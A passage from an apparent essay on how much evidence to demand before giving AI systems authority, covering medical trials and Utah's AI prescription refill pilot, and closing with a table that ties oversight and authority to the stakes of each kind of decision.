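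But the hospital could give the machine a tenth of the cases for a year. The machine would then cause about six deaths or about 30, which are easy to tell apart. On average, the trial would cause less than one extra death. If the machine proved better, each further year of demanding proof would lead to 40 avoidable deaths. A good trial would therefore turn a weak case against delay into a strong one.

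The alternative may also be no care at all. Utah's AI office says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental healthcare. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, who helps run Doctronic, says 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. But his company sells renewals, and many people skip pills for reasons a faster renewal wouldn't fix, such as side effects.

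Physicians' groups reply that patients need more than speed. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". That is a good reason to test whether the AI notices when a patient needs a different drug, and to hold someone responsible for its decisions. But it is not a good reason to refuse a trial, since a patient who can't get an appointment gets none of these.

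### How much evidence for which decision?

An owner can learn most of what matters by using the machine when its mistakes are minor and easy to undo, but needs evidence before using it when its mistakes can kill people.

| Kind of decision | Example | Evidence to ask for | Authority to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and quick to undo | Drafting a rota, reordering napkins | Automatic checks, a spending limit and regular samples | Acts alone |
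| Costly but recoverable | Setting prices, signing a supply contract | A shadow trial, red-teaming and tests with conflicting goals | Acts within limits, with daily review |
| Hard for one person to recover from | Dismissing a worker, refusing a loan | Comparison with people on the same cases, appeals that reverse mistakes, and someone legally answerable | Recommends |
| Could injure or kill one person | Prescribing a strong drug | All of the above, a staged handover, tests in unfamiliar conditions and a fallback that staff have practised | Needs approval each time, then gains authority in stages |
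| Could kill many people at once | Keeping aircraft apart | All of the above, a proven simulator, near-miss data, a safety case checked by outsiders and separate equipment that limits the harm | Runs in shadow, then recommends |
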